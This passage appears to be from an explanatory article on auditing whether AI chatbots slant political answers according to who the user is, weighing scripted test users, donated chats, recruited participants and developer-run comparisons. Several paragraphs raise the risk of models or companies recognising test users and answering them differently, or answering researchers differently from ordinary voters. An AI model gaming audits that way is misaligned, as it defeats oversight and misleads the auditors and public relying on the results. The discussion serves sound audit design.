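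Such an archive would also preserve answers from models that companies later withdraw, such as Grok 3. It would be fairly cheap because software can run the tests and AI judges can score the answers, though people would need to check a sample of the scores. Testing memory costs more because the invented users need accounts with a plausible history.

Developers could learn to recognize the standard users, especially if the scripts were public. Even without meaning to cheat, a company that trained its models to do well on the published questions might fix its answers to those but not to similar ones. Auditors could publish old scripts and keep the current ones secret. They should also vary the style of the questions, because a model may answer differently when they seem to come from a researcher rather than an ordinary voter.

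Donated conversations are more realistic, but protecting donors' privacy can remove the evidence researchers need. The Princeton researchers let participants hide passages and ran software to remove sensitive information. Either step could remove part of an answer that begins with the user's union membership and then recommends a candidate, which is the kind of answer the researchers need to see. They could reduce this loss by scoring answers on the participant's own computer and collecting only the scores, but then nobody could check the scores against the text.

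Recruiting people is expensive, and those who agree may not be typical. A small sample can also miss rare cases. If one user in 200 got a badly slanted answer, a study of 160 people would have about a 45 percent chance of missing all such users. Companies would find it harder to give special treatment to real accounts than to invented users, but they could still do it if they noticed many accounts suddenly sending identical questions.

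Only AI developers can measure how much answers depend on the user across millions of accounts. OpenAI could take a random sample of political questions, answer each again without the user's personal information, compare the two answers and publish totals that don't identify anyone. The risk is that OpenAI would choose the questions, the scoring method and perhaps which results to publish. Outside researchers could limit its control by setting the method in advance, as Timoneda did when he registered his study, and by inspecting a small sample of conversations under strict privacy rules.

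The EU's Digital Services Act may let European researchers request such data for ChatGPT. Invented users would still be useful for checking the company's figures. If OpenAI reported almost no audience dependence while the truck driver and the climate volunteer kept getting opposite answers, auditors would know to investigate that discrepancy. Agreement between the company's figures and the test results would be weaker evidence, because a company that had learned to recognize the test users could produce it too.
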